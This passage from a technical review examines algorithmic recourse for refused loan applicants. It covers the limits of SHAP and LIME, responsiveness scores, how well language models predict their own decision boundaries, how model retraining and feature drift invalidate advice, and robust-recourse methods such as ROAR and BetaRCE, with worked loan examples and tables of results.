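*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a second impossibility result, which needs no assumption about continuity. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its baseline output, which for SHAP is the average. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the person's data.

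This can happen, for example, when a lender's model uses only savings. The model gives an applicant with $2,000 an output of 7, and the average output is 11. Completeness then requires the score for savings to be 7 − 11 = −4. In one version of the model, every further $1,000 raises her output by a point. In another, her output falls to 5 as her savings grow to $4,000 and then rises, while different outputs for wealthier savers keep the average at 11. A rich class of models has room for both versions. The score is −4 in each, so she cannot tell from it whether another $1,000 would help or hurt.

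Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to recourse. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads most applicants. It also does not cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the gap. They favour deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For the saver, that means entering $3,000, $4,000 and so on until the decision changes.

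### Counting the changes that work

Cheon and colleagues turn this kind of querying into a feature score. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of feasible changes to that feature, made on its own, that lead to approval. Their software first lists every value the person could feasibly give the feature and updates any other features that would change as a result. It then runs the model on each resulting point and counts the approvals. If there are too many values to list, the software draws a random sample.

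In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been turned down. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would get him approved, which gives that feature a score of 1. His age has a score of 0.

Lenders often use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they give refused applicants. Cheon and colleagues tested how useful such reasons are by training models on three public lending datasets and listing the four highest-scoring features for each refused applicant. With logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset about home equity credit lines, 92.7% of the LIME explanations and 77.3% of the SHAP explanations contained no feature that could lead to approval if changed on its own.

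Those figures make the two methods look worse than they are. In the same experiment, 22.2% of refused applicants had no feasible route to approval at all, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. So 59% of the explanations would have failed the test whichever four features they listed, including some that may have listed a pair that works in combination. It is fairer to compare the methods with the 41% of refused applicants for whom one change was enough. The table gives all its figures as percentages of refused applicants:

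| Dataset | Model | One change could be enough | LIME listed such a feature | SHAP listed such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |
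| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 58.2% | 56.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP listed a useful feature for about three-quarters of the applicants who had one. On German credit it did so for almost none, partly because applicants can change only 9 of that dataset's 36 features. Dropping the unchangeable features before ranking the rest raised SHAP's figure for logistic regression on German credit from zero to 34.9%, still less than half of what was possible. On HELOC the figure rose only from 22.7% to 29.7%, so most of the shortfall there has another cause.

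Knowing which feature to change may not help a person who doesn't also know in which direction and by how much. Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, this time with continuous features. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she brought this below about 50%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not if she brought it to 55%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and a change in income would lead to approval only if it was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the explanations listed even one feature for which any change past some threshold would lead to approval and the required change was in the direction most people would expect. No explanation consisted entirely of such features.

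Explanations built from responsiveness scores listed only features that could win approval alone, but this result was guaranteed because the method leaves out any feature with a score of zero. Applicants who need to change two features at once get no list, although the lender could at least warn them that no single change will be enough. A feature's score also depends on the range of changes the software considers. The first loan applicant, at (5, 2), needs savings of at least 5. If the software considers savings up to 12, then 7 of the 10 units above her present savings lead to approval, a score of 0.7. If it considers savings up to 102, her score is 0.97, although saving has become no easier for her. Cheon and colleagues describe a variant that accounts for how difficult each change is, which would help if the lender knew this. Their basic score is best used to test whether changing a feature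 alone can lead to approval, and it does this much better than SHAP or LIME.

### Asking a language model what would change its answer

When a language model makes the decision, the applicant can skip the scores and ask it what would have led to a different answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such answers in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets, each containing every possible combination of a few features. One had 1,920 combinations of age and education, from which the models had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease. Seven language models made a prediction for every case, which revealed each model's entire decision boundary. Each model then had to alter each case so that its own prediction would change. An answer counted as valid if the same model changed its prediction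 when given the altered case in a new conversation. Knowing the whole boundary also let the researchers measure how far each answer was from the smallest change that would have worked.

With no further instructions, the models gave valid answers on the income data 97% of the time on average, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was valid in every case on all three datasets, yet it overshot the nearest workable change by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income data fell to 36%, mostly because the changes were too small to cross the decision boundary. Across all models and datasets, the models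 found the exact smallest change 2.9% of the time without this instruction and 14.9% with it. A loan applicant could be told to become much richer than approval requires or, if the model was asked for the smallest change, could save for a year and be refused again.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the models did not seem to try to predict their own behaviour. The 30 reasoning traces they examined from one DeepSeek model referred to the boundary of some external model and never mentioned what the DeepSeek model itself would answer. Explicitly instructing models to predict their own behaviour raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers ruled out random variation in the predictions, because for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed answers on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. They also ruled out poor arithmetic, at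 least for the stronger models, since o3 always picked out the closest of four cases correctly.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The success rate rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. But nobody can list every possible film review, so a much smaller edit might also have worked. Swapping "terrible" for "great" to reverse a classification is also easier than finding a threshold in age and education. When the models first named the words behind their decision, their edits became smaller and agreed better with human judgments but changed the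 classification less often, so the explanations were again more convincing but less faithful.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, for ordinary explanations instead of edits. Other language models predicted each model's answer on a similar real case that differed in up to two features, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models predicted incorrectly after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were exchanged, it chose to swerve. Such explanations can improve an outsider's predictions on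 average and still be a poor basis for one person's decision. The test also did not measure how large a change would be enough to alter an answer.

A model may not explain or predict its own behaviour much better than another model can. In the same study, a model's own explanation removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the errors than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, using thousands of edits whose effects they had measured. The models' predictions became much better, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement seems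 to come from the data on past edits.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predicting model three tools for reading a language model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None improved its predictions. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the concept that an edit would alter and the behaviour in question. One tool describes activations in plain language, but its output included an explicit statement that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

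The effect of changing an input on a model's output can be simple to find by experiment. Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can run the edited prompt instead of asking for a prediction of what the edit will do.

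## How often does retraining defeat advice that was correct when given?

The applicant at (5, 2) follows the lender's advice and saves $250 a month for a year. Meanwhile, the lender refits its model on newer loans, and the rule becomes 1.2·x1 + 0.7·x2 ≥ 10. She returns at (5, 5), scores 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, and the lender refuses her again. Under the new rule, she needed to add $3,714 to her original savings, rather than the $3,000 stated in the lender's letter.

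The other two options in her flipset were just as correct on the day she received them, and both would still have worked. Earning $30,000 more would have taken her to (8, 2) and a score of 11. Earning $10,000 more and saving $2,000 more would have taken her to (6, 4) and a score of exactly 10.

### The first measurements

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made the first systematic study of how often retraining defeats advice. They trained a model on one sample and computed advice for the people it refused. They then trained a second model, of the same type and with the same settings, on another sample and measured the invalidation rate, which is the share of the advice that the second model would reject.

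Rawal and colleagues used three pairs of samples. The first is American-style bail records from 1978 and 1980, with about 8,500 people in each year. The second is school results from Jordan (129 students) and Kuwait (122 students), where the model predicts who will pass. The third is the German credit dataset before and after a correction, with 900 people in each version. The advice came from the methods of Wachter and colleagues and of Ustun and colleagues. For German credit, where a causal model was available, they also tested a causal method by Karimi and colleagues. The table gives the invalidation rates as rounded percentages. "None" means the method found no advice to give.

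| Model | Bail, Ustun | Bail, Wachter | Schools, Ustun | Schools, Wachter | Credit, Ustun | Credit, Wachter | Credit, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97 | 98 | 77 | 66 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 3 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | not tested |
| Random forest | 0 | 1 | none | 76 | 35 | 37 | 96 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0 | none | 57 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Small neural network | 19 | 91 | none | 50 | none | none | none |
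| Larger neural network | 0 | 0 | none | 30 | 0 | 0 | none |

Advice failed even when the models were accurate. On the bail data, logistic regression was 94% accurate before retraining and 95.4% after it, yet nearly all the advice failed. Causal knowledge did not prevent the failures either, because a structural causal model gives no information about where retraining will put the decision boundary.

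The school figures deserve less weight than the others because they rest on very few students and compare two countries. A student in Jordan would not reapply to a model trained in Kuwait, so the comparison is closer to replacing one population with another than to a bank periodically refitting its model.

### Why the cheapest advice is at risk

Many of the rates are close to 0 or 100, as one would expect from methods that search for the smallest change. The search stops as soon as the model's output becomes favourable, so it sends people to the boundary or just past it. If the lender raises its pass mark from 10 to 10.1, everyone who made only the smallest change needed to reach 10 will fail, whereas they will all pass if it lowers the mark to 9.9. An invalidation rate may therefore depend more on which way the boundary moved than on how far.

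Rawal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in artificial data. They drew two independent features, made the outcome favourable whenever their sum was at least zero, and refitted a logistic regression after shifting the features' means. The further they raised the means, the more of the advice failed, but lowering the means caused no failures. The relation between features and outcome stayed the same throughout, and every model was more than 99% accurate, so covariate shift was enough to cause the failures.

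Rawal and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, cheaper advice is more likely to fail. They split the cost of advice into two parts:

cost = q + l

Here q is the distance from the person to the boundary, and l is the distance from the boundary to the advised point. The proof compares two pieces of advice for one person. It assumes that q has the same expected value for both and that retraining moves the boundary by a random amount that averages zero. The advice that requires the smaller change must then have a smaller expected l, so a smaller shift in the boundary can make it fail.

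For a linear model they went further and calculated a failure rate. They assume that each step of the search past the boundary has the same chance of being the last, which gives l an exponential distribution. If the average overshoot is m and the boundary moves outwards by δ, parallel to itself, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−δ/m)

Suppose the lender's advice overshoots the pass mark by half a point on average. If the mark then rises by half a point, 63% of the advice fails. With an average overshoot of two points, the same rise defeats only 22%. Rawal and colleagues present the formula behind these figures as a lower bound for nonlinear models too, but it applies only when the boundary moves against the applicants.

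Retraining can also tilt the boundary, and then the kind of change the applicant makes matters as well as the margin. Every option in the loan applicant's flipset scored exactly 10 under the old rule, with no overshoot, but only one failed under the new rule. If the new rule had instead been 0.9·x1 + 1.2·x2 ≥ 10, saving $3,000 would have worked, with a score of 10.5, while the $30,000 raise would have failed, with 9.6.

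### Retraining on the same data

A lender can defeat its own advice by retraining on the same data. Often many models fit a dataset about equally well but disagree about particular people (predictive multiplicity). These models tend to disagree near their decision boundaries, which is where applicants end up if they follow advice that asks for the smallest change needed for approval.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested whether advice from one credit model would work on others with similar error rates. They compared methods that look for the smallest change with one that looks for profiles resembling real applicants. The second kind of advice, which they call data-supported, carried over better in almost every comparison but required larger changes. They prove that these changes would be less than twice as large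 as the smallest ones if the method had a perfect model of the data, and they expect a larger difference in practice.

One refused borrower in their data had been 30 to 59 days late three times, 60 to 89 days late never, and more than 90 days late four times. The advice from Ustun and colleagues' method was to reduce the first count to two and raise the second from zero to two. The advice from the data-supported method was to have no late payments at all. The first model may reward two extra late payments because of a quirk in how it was fitted to the data, but another equally accurate model is unlikely to share that quirk.

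Rawal and colleagues report that data-supported advice was not consistently safer. Their finding conflicts with this result less than it appears to, because the method they counted as data-supported, from Ustun and colleagues, was one that Pawelczyk and colleagues had put in the smallest-change group.

Even trivial changes in how a neural network is trained can invalidate earlier advice. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained 100 new networks, each time removing one randomly chosen record from the training data. They trained another 100 on identical data with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights. The table shows how much of the advice failed on their three credit datasets, for two methods of searching for advice. One method penalises distance from the person's data, and the other searches within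 a gradually growing radius around it. The table's cost figures are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Search | Average cost | Failed after removing one record | Failed after changing the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Distance penalty | 4.49 | 36% | 56% |
| German credit | Growing radius | 1.02 | 28% | 61% |
| HELOC | Distance penalty | 0.11 | 55% | 61% |
| HELOC | Growing radius | 0.32 | 4% | 11% |
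| Taiwanese credit | Distance penalty | 2.65 | 27% | 72% |
| Taiwanese credit | Growing radius | 0.75 | 4% | 24% |

The worst rate in the study was 94%, on medical data about seizures. Logistic regression would largely avoid this particular problem because it normally has a single best fit to a given dataset, so refitting it from a different starting point gives the same boundary.

Black and colleagues dispute the idea that advice is safer in deep networks when it asks for a larger change. On the Taiwanese data, the distance-penalty advice asked for changes three and a half times as large as the other advice did, and failed three times as often after a change of seed. Across all the methods, the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates on any dataset, and 6% or less on five of the six. A linear model has one straight boundary, so going further past it always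 adds safety, but a network's boundary can bend back, so a person who moves away from one part of it may approach another. One credit model described earlier would approve a borrower who used 66% of her available credit, or less than 50%, but not 55%, so she would be refused if she aimed for 66% and overshot to 55%.

This does not refute the theorem of Rawal and colleagues, whose assumptions suit a single boundary. Black and colleagues also found that stable advice tends to require more than the minimum change. Some extra change seems necessary for stability, but an applicant can make it and still end up where retraining could reverse the decision.

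### Newer measurements

The early studies tested different kinds of change, so their rates are hard to compare. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested the same advice against eight kinds of change, including new random starting weights, resampled training data, added or deleted records, altered labels, different network designs and small random changes to a trained network's parameters. For each of four datasets, they trained five small networks and made 200 changed versions of each.

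On the breast cancer dataset, advice from Wachter and colleagues' method was still valid 96% of the time after small changes to the parameters, but only 50% of the time after retraining from new starting weights. Yet across the four datasets, new starting weights changed an average of just 4.6% of the networks' predictions on ordinary test cases. A lender could find that its old and new models agree about more than 95% of people and not notice that half the advice it had already given was no longer valid.

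That 50% is the lowest rate reported for the method on this dataset, and patients generally cannot change their tumour measurements on advice. Of the other three datasets, only HELOC concerns lending. Even so, the result agrees with Black and colleagues, who found that changing the random seed defeated between 11% and 78% of smallest-change advice on credit data, depending on the dataset and the search. For small neural networks and advice that stops at the decision boundary, retraining defeats the advice often enough that nobody should promise it will still work.

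*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on corrected German credit data with seven methods designed to withstand changes to the model. With a neural network, between 34% and 100% of the advice remained valid after the correction, depending on the method, and four of the methods fell between 68% and 76%. The test did not include ordinary advice, so it does not show how much of that would have remained valid.

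Rawal and colleagues had found no failures for their larger network on the same pair of datasets. But that network was only 66% accurate before the correction, and approving everyone would have been about 70% accurate, because that is the share of good risks in the German credit data. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to advice from a useful network.

### What delay does to a fixed model's advice

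Advice can also fail when the lender's model stays the same. Suppose the rule is still x1 + x2 ≥ 10, and the applicant saves the $3,000 as advised. During the year her rent rises, and she has to withdraw $500 from the savings she already had. She ends at (5, 4.5), scores 9.5, and the lender refuses her.

In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) use a structural causal model in which each variable depends on past values and new random influences. The three-step calculation for the loan applicant assumed that her unobserved factors would stay the same. De Toni and colleagues prove that such a calculation cannot determine a person's future exactly if those factors vary at random, because next year's values do not exist yet, so even a perfect causal model can support only a forecast. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026)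 relax the same assumption by letting some unobserved conditions persist between applications while others are redrawn.

De Toni and colleagues prove that the best advice for a group of similar people remains the best after any delay, provided that the statistical pattern of the features is stable over time and the classifier is fixed. If there is a trend, no fixed safety margin protects the advice against every combination of trend and delay.

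They also limit how much a person's score can change between time t, when she gets the advice, and time t + τ, when she returns. Let β be the weights of a linear model, x the features she would have after following the advice, d the number of features, and k a limit on the size of every weight and feature value. Then

average change in score ≤ k√d · (average ‖β(t+τ) − β(t)‖ + average ‖x(t+τ) − x(t)‖)

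The first distance in the brackets measures how far retraining has moved the weights, and the second measures how far the person's features have drifted. (The printed theorem applies the factor k√d only to the first distance, but the corollary after it applies the factor to both, as the algebra requires.) If the features follow a trend, the limit grows with the change that trend produces during the delay. Advice is safe on average only while its margin exceeds the limit, so advice that takes a person only as far as the decision boundary leaves no margin for changes in the weights or features.

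The limit can be very loose. In the loan example, the weights moved from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.7), a distance of 0.36. If no weight or feature value can exceed 10, the formula allows a change of up to 5.1 points, but the applicant lost only half a point. As the limit grows, the guarantee weakens, but the advice may still work.

De Toni and colleagues added artificial trends and seasonal swings to three realistic datasets and kept the classifier fixed. They tested six versions of existing methods, all with a safety margin. On the loan data, between 78% and 92% of the advice was valid at step 50, depending on the method. The range fell to 39% to 65% at step 60 and 7% to 39% at step 100. On census data about income, no method lost more than 11 percentage points over the same period. On data about criminal defendants, validity fell, partly recovered and fell again for several methods. The experiment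 shows that drift in people's features can invalidate advice even when the classifier stays the same. But the steps have no fixed length in months and the researchers chose the strength of the trends, so the results can't be used to predict how long advice to a real borrower will remain valid.

De Toni and colleagues also propose a method that forecasts a person's features and looks for advice that will work at the forecast date. On the loan data, it recommended raising income, the feature with the trend, while the other methods left income out. At step 100, its advice was still valid 72% of the time, compared with 39% for the best alternative, although its results varied greatly between runs. On the defendant data, it underestimated the trend, and its advice ended up valid 78% of the time, compared with 87% for the best ordinary method.

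Issuing new advice when the old advice fails is only a partial remedy. The loan applicant at (5, 5) now needs another $714 in savings under the retrained rule, which will take her about three months, and the target may move again before she reaches it. Where only a fixed number of people can succeed, other applicants can also move the target. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pass mark that depends on who else applies.

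### The missing evidence from real applicants

All these failure rates come from computer experiments. A limited search found no field study of people who received such advice, acted on it and applied again. De Toni and colleagues note that banks hold records of people who reapply, but that these records are usually proprietary. Plečko and colleagues have developed methods for analysing what they call recourse data, which describe the same person before and after acting.

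Most of the experiments on retraining place each person exactly at the advised point, but real people overshoot or fall short, so field data could show considerably different failure rates. The loan applicant would have scored 10.2 under the new rule and got the loan if she had saved $4,000 instead of $3,000, but with only $2,500 she would have failed even under the old rule. Failure rates among real applicants will also depend on how many people give up before they reapply and how much each lender's model changes in the meantime.

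## Can advice be designed to survive a change of model?

A lender that expects to refit its model can use robust recourse, which looks for the cheapest change that every model within a stated range would accept. ("Robust" has another sense here than in Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, where it concerned small changes in the person's data.) With S as the set of models the lender considers possible, the problem is:

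minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept for every f in S

Researchers call this a minimax problem because the search is for the advice that does least badly under whichever model in the set is worst for it.

For a linear rule, the worst model has a simple form. Suppose the rule accepts anyone with w·x ≥ b, and retraining may move each weight by at most e while b stays the same. If weight i moves by δi, the score changes by δi·xi. That change does most damage when δi has its full size e and the opposite sign to xi, which costs the applicant e·|xi|. Adding up the features gives the worst-case score:

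w·x − e · (|x1| + … + |xd|)

Income and savings are positive, so the worst model for the loan applicant lowers both weights from 1 to 1 − e. With e = 0.3, she needs 0.7·(x1 + x2) ≥ 10, so her income and savings must total about 14.3. Her income is 5, so she needs savings of 9.3, and the lender would tell her to save about $7,300 more instead of $3,000. The retrained rule that rejected her earlier, 1.2·x1 + 0.7·x2 ≥ 10, is in this set of models. With savings of 9.3, she would score 12.5 under that rule and get the loan.

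The price of the promise rises steeply with e:

| Largest change in each weight | Total needed | Extra savings | Time at $250 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $3,000 | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | $4,100 | 1 year 4 months |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | $7,300 | 2 years 5 months |
| 0.5 | 20 | $13,000 | 4 years 4 months |
| 0.9 | 100 | $93,000 | 31 years |
| 1 | no total is enough | none | never |

Under the retrained rule, $3,714 would have been enough, so the amount in the robust advice is almost twice what she turned out to need. Following it also takes her more than twice as long as following the original advice, which gives the lender more time to retrain. Suppose each weight could fall by 0.3 every year instead of by 0.3 in total. After t years of saving, her total is 7 + 3t, and the worst model multiplies it by 1 − 0.3t. The product peaks at about 7.2 after six months and then falls, so no robust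 advice exists for her at this rate of saving.

### How ROAR searches for robust advice

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* brought this idea to recourse with a method called ROAR. It replaces the strict requirement of acceptance with a penalty, and looks for the x′ that minimises

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f with weights w + δ, at x′) + λ · cost(x, x′)

The loss ℓ is large when the model is far from accepting x′, and λ sets how heavily the applicant's effort counts. Δ is the set of possible changes to the weights. It can be a box, which limits the change to each weight separately, or a ball, which limits the overall size of the change.

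If the model is a neural network, ROAR first uses LIME to fit a linear model around the applicant's data, then works with the linear model's weights. Starting from her present data, it finds the δ that makes the loss largest. It then moves x′ a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss and cost under that worst model. A different δ may be worst at the new point, so ROAR repeats both steps until the objective converges. The procedure comes from adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand the most damaging changes to its inputs, but ROAR considers changes to the weights instead.

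ROAR penalizes rejection but does not require acceptance, so a large λ can make it stop before the worst model accepts. In the tests on real data, the researchers chose the λ that made the most advice work on the original model. That choice does not ensure that the advice works throughout Δ.

ROAR was tested on three changes of data: from the original German credit records to a corrected version, from earlier to later years of Californian small-business loans, and from one Portuguese school to another. Each cell in the table gives the average total change the advice required, summed over all features, and the share of the advice that the second model accepted.

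| Change of data | Model | Wachter | Ustun | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit correction | Logistic regression | 1.02, 54% | 0.85, 53% | 3.13, 94% |
| Later loans | Logistic regression | 3.57, 31% | 1.50, 16% | 3.14, 98% |
| Other school | Logistic regression | 8.37, 29% | 5.29, 43% | 10.88, 67% |
| Credit correction | Neural network | 0.55, 47% | 0.38, 31% | 1.83, 72% |
| Later loans | Neural network | 3.78, 52% | 1.39, 65% | 4.90, 97% |
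| Other school | Neural network | 10.09, 48% | 9.02, 83% | 21.05, 97% |

ROAR's advice survived most often in every row of the table. The paper adds that this does not substantially increase the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where ROAR's advice has two to five times the cost of Ustun and colleagues' in every row. The paper also proves an upper limit on the extra cost, but at any confidence above about 86%, one term in that limit exceeds the largest distance between any two people in the data, so the limit offers applicants little protection.

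ROAR may succeed partly because it recommends larger changes. On the corrected credit data, a causal method with no protection against retraining reached 93% validity with logistic regression by recommending changes of size 4.73. But size can't be the whole explanation, because on the later loans, Wachter and colleagues' method recommended a larger change than ROAR did, and only 31% of its advice survived.

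ROAR's advice for the credit data also had a weakness before any correction, as only 78% of it worked on the original neural network. The likely cause is the linear approximation, which can put the boundary in the wrong place. More than a fifth of the applicants would have followed demanding, supposedly robust advice and still been refused by the original network.

### Finding the cheapest robust advice

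The minimax problem is not convex even for linear models, so a search by small steps can settle on advice that demands more effort than necessary. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) describes an algorithm that provably finds the best advice for linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression, when each weight may move by up to a fixed amount. Against a given worst model, a unit of effort improves the score most when spent on the feature with the largest weight. The algorithm therefore changes only that feature, until further change is no longer worth the effort. If the feature reaches zero first, the worst model changes, and the algorithm recalculates before continuing.

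A lender can also guarantee its advice at a lower cost to the applicant by assuming the model will change less. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) limits the overall change in the weights. In the simplest version, all the weights share one budget. With a budget of 0.3, the worst model subtracts the full 0.3 from the weight on the applicant's larger feature. If she saves, her savings soon become the larger feature, and she needs 5 + 0.7·x2 ≥ 10, or about $5,100 more in savings.

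Their algorithm lists every model that differs from the original in a single weight by the full budget, which gives two candidates per feature. For each candidate, it finds the least demanding advice for which that candidate is the worst model, and it keeps the best result. The paper states that this works for every finite p, where p determines how the individual changes combine into an overall size. The argument holds when the sizes of the changes are added together (p = 1). It seems to fail for straight-line distance (p = 2), where spreading the change does more harm. At (5, 5), a budget of 0.3 lowers the applicant's score by 1.5 points when used on one weight and by 2.1 when spread evenly over both.

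Kyaw and colleagues ran their experiments with the shared budget, for which the proof is sound. They compared methods by "price", which is the loss under the worst model plus λ times the cost. For logistic regression on German credit, with a budget of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the optimal price was 0.85 and ROAR's was 1.03. On the small-business loans, with λ = 0.01, the prices were 0.04 and 1.04. So part of ROAR's price came from its search rather than from robustness. ROAR also tended to change every feature when λ was small, while the optimal algorithms changed only a few.

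When every weight could instead move by 0.5, the optimal price on German credit rose from 0.85 to 1.12 for logistic regression and, with λ = 0.7, from 4.25 to 83.85 for a neural network. The lower prices come with a weaker guarantee, because the larger set of models includes every model within the shared budget. For neural networks, the guarantee holds only for the linear approximation, and on the small-business loans no method's advice reached full validity against the worst networks.

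### Using a forecast of the next model

A lender usually knows something about its next model, such as whether it intends to tighten its policy. Kayastha and colleagues let it use such a forecast without relying on it completely. They score each piece of advice in two ways, using the same notion of price:

R = its price under the worst model − the lowest possible worst-case price

C = its price under the forecast model − the lowest possible price under that model

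The method then minimises β·R + (1 − β)·C. It does not use the forecast at β = 1 and relies on the forecast entirely at β = 0.

Suppose the lender forecasts that the rule will become 1.2·x1 + 0.7·x2 ≥ 10. If it trusts the forecast, it tells the applicant to save $3,714 more. She succeeds if the forecast is right, but if both weights become 0.9 instead, she scores about 9.6 and fails. Saving the full $7,300 would have been enough under either rule. In the experiments, making fully robust advice slightly less robust often made it much better when the forecast was correct. Advice based entirely on the forecast got sharply worse as the forecast became less accurate.

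Kayastha and colleagues also tested the fully robust version on models retrained on shifted data. Its validity often approached 100%, unlike ROAR's, but gaining the last few percentage points could require very large changes from the applicant. The method also needs a forecast, which the researchers constructed themselves in these experiments. A real lender would have to show that it can predict how its model will change when refitted, although it is better placed to do so than the applicant.

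### Testing advice on models trained in advance

Few lenders could say how far their model's weights will move, although assuming a limit is convenient for proofs. They can more easily list what they might do when they retrain, such as use a new random seed, a resampled training set or a network of a different size. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) uses such a list to define a distribution of possible replacement models. Its method, BetaRCE, aims for advice that works on at least a chosen share of that distribution, with a chosen level of confidence.

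BetaRCE trains a sample of replacement models in advance and tests the advice on each. From the number that accept the advice, it calculates a plausible range for the share of all such models that would accept it, and approves the advice if the low end of that range is high enough. With 32 replacement models, all 32 must accept for BetaRCE to promise 90% validity at 95% confidence. If the advice fails, BetaRCE samples points at growing distances around it until one passes. It can start from advice produced by any method, and the lender can use the same 32 models for every applicant.

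These are the results for neural networks on HELOC when the researchers changed the random seed:

| Method | Distance from applicant | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no protection | 2.78 | 75.2% |
| RBR, built for shifts in the data | 1.68 | 70.6% |
| ROAR | 19.80 | 58.8% |
| RobX, which seeks stable surroundings | 3.94 | 95.5% |
| BetaRCE, aiming for 90% | 2.91 | 90.2% |

BetaRCE met its target here with a small increase in distance. But when the training data were resampled, the advice had to be 4.50 away from the applicant, and its validity was 88.0%, slightly below the target.

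ROAR's result is so poor that it probably reflects a failed search more than a flaw in the minimax idea. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, each scaled from 0 to 1, ROAR recommended changes that added up to 10.9 on average, but any total above 8 would take a person outside the range of the data. Stępka and colleagues had tuned ROAR's settings, so a lender that used it on a neural network might well have the same problem.

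*ElliCE* (2026) bases its set of models on accuracy. It approximates the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that fit the data about equally well, by an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and finds advice that works under every model in the ellipsoid. The box in the loan example does not take accuracy into account. With e = 0.3, the worst model in the box gives both features a weight of 0.7, so the average applicant, at (6, 5), would score 7.7 and be refused. If most such applicants repay, that model fits the data badly, and the lender would have little reason to adopt it. Excluding such models can reduce how much the applicant has to change.

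Black and colleagues had earlier proposed stable-neighbour search, which looks near an ordinary piece of advice for a point where the network's output changes slowly. A slightly different network is less likely to reverse its decision at such a point. They proposed the method because they had found that distance from the applicant is a poor guide to stability in deep networks. The method offers no guarantee, but it does not define a set, so the lender does not have to say in advance how its model will change.

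### Aiming at a moving pass mark

All these methods account for changes to the model but not for competition between applicants. Ceccon and colleagues simulate this competition while keeping the scoring model fixed. Only a set number of applicants can succeed in each round, so the pass mark depends on who applies, including people who return after following advice. They train one system to choose a target score and another to find feature changes that reach it, preferably in features that people find easier to change. The advice should hold for T rounds, so that nobody has to reapply immediately.

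When the advice was to reach the most recent pass mark, only about 40% of the people who did so and reapplied were accepted. The trained system could raise this to about 95%, but only by setting higher targets, which fewer people reached. The longer the advice had to stay valid, the fewer people managed to follow it. A fixed safety margin also helped, but at the same reliability, fewer people could carry out the advice than with a learned target.

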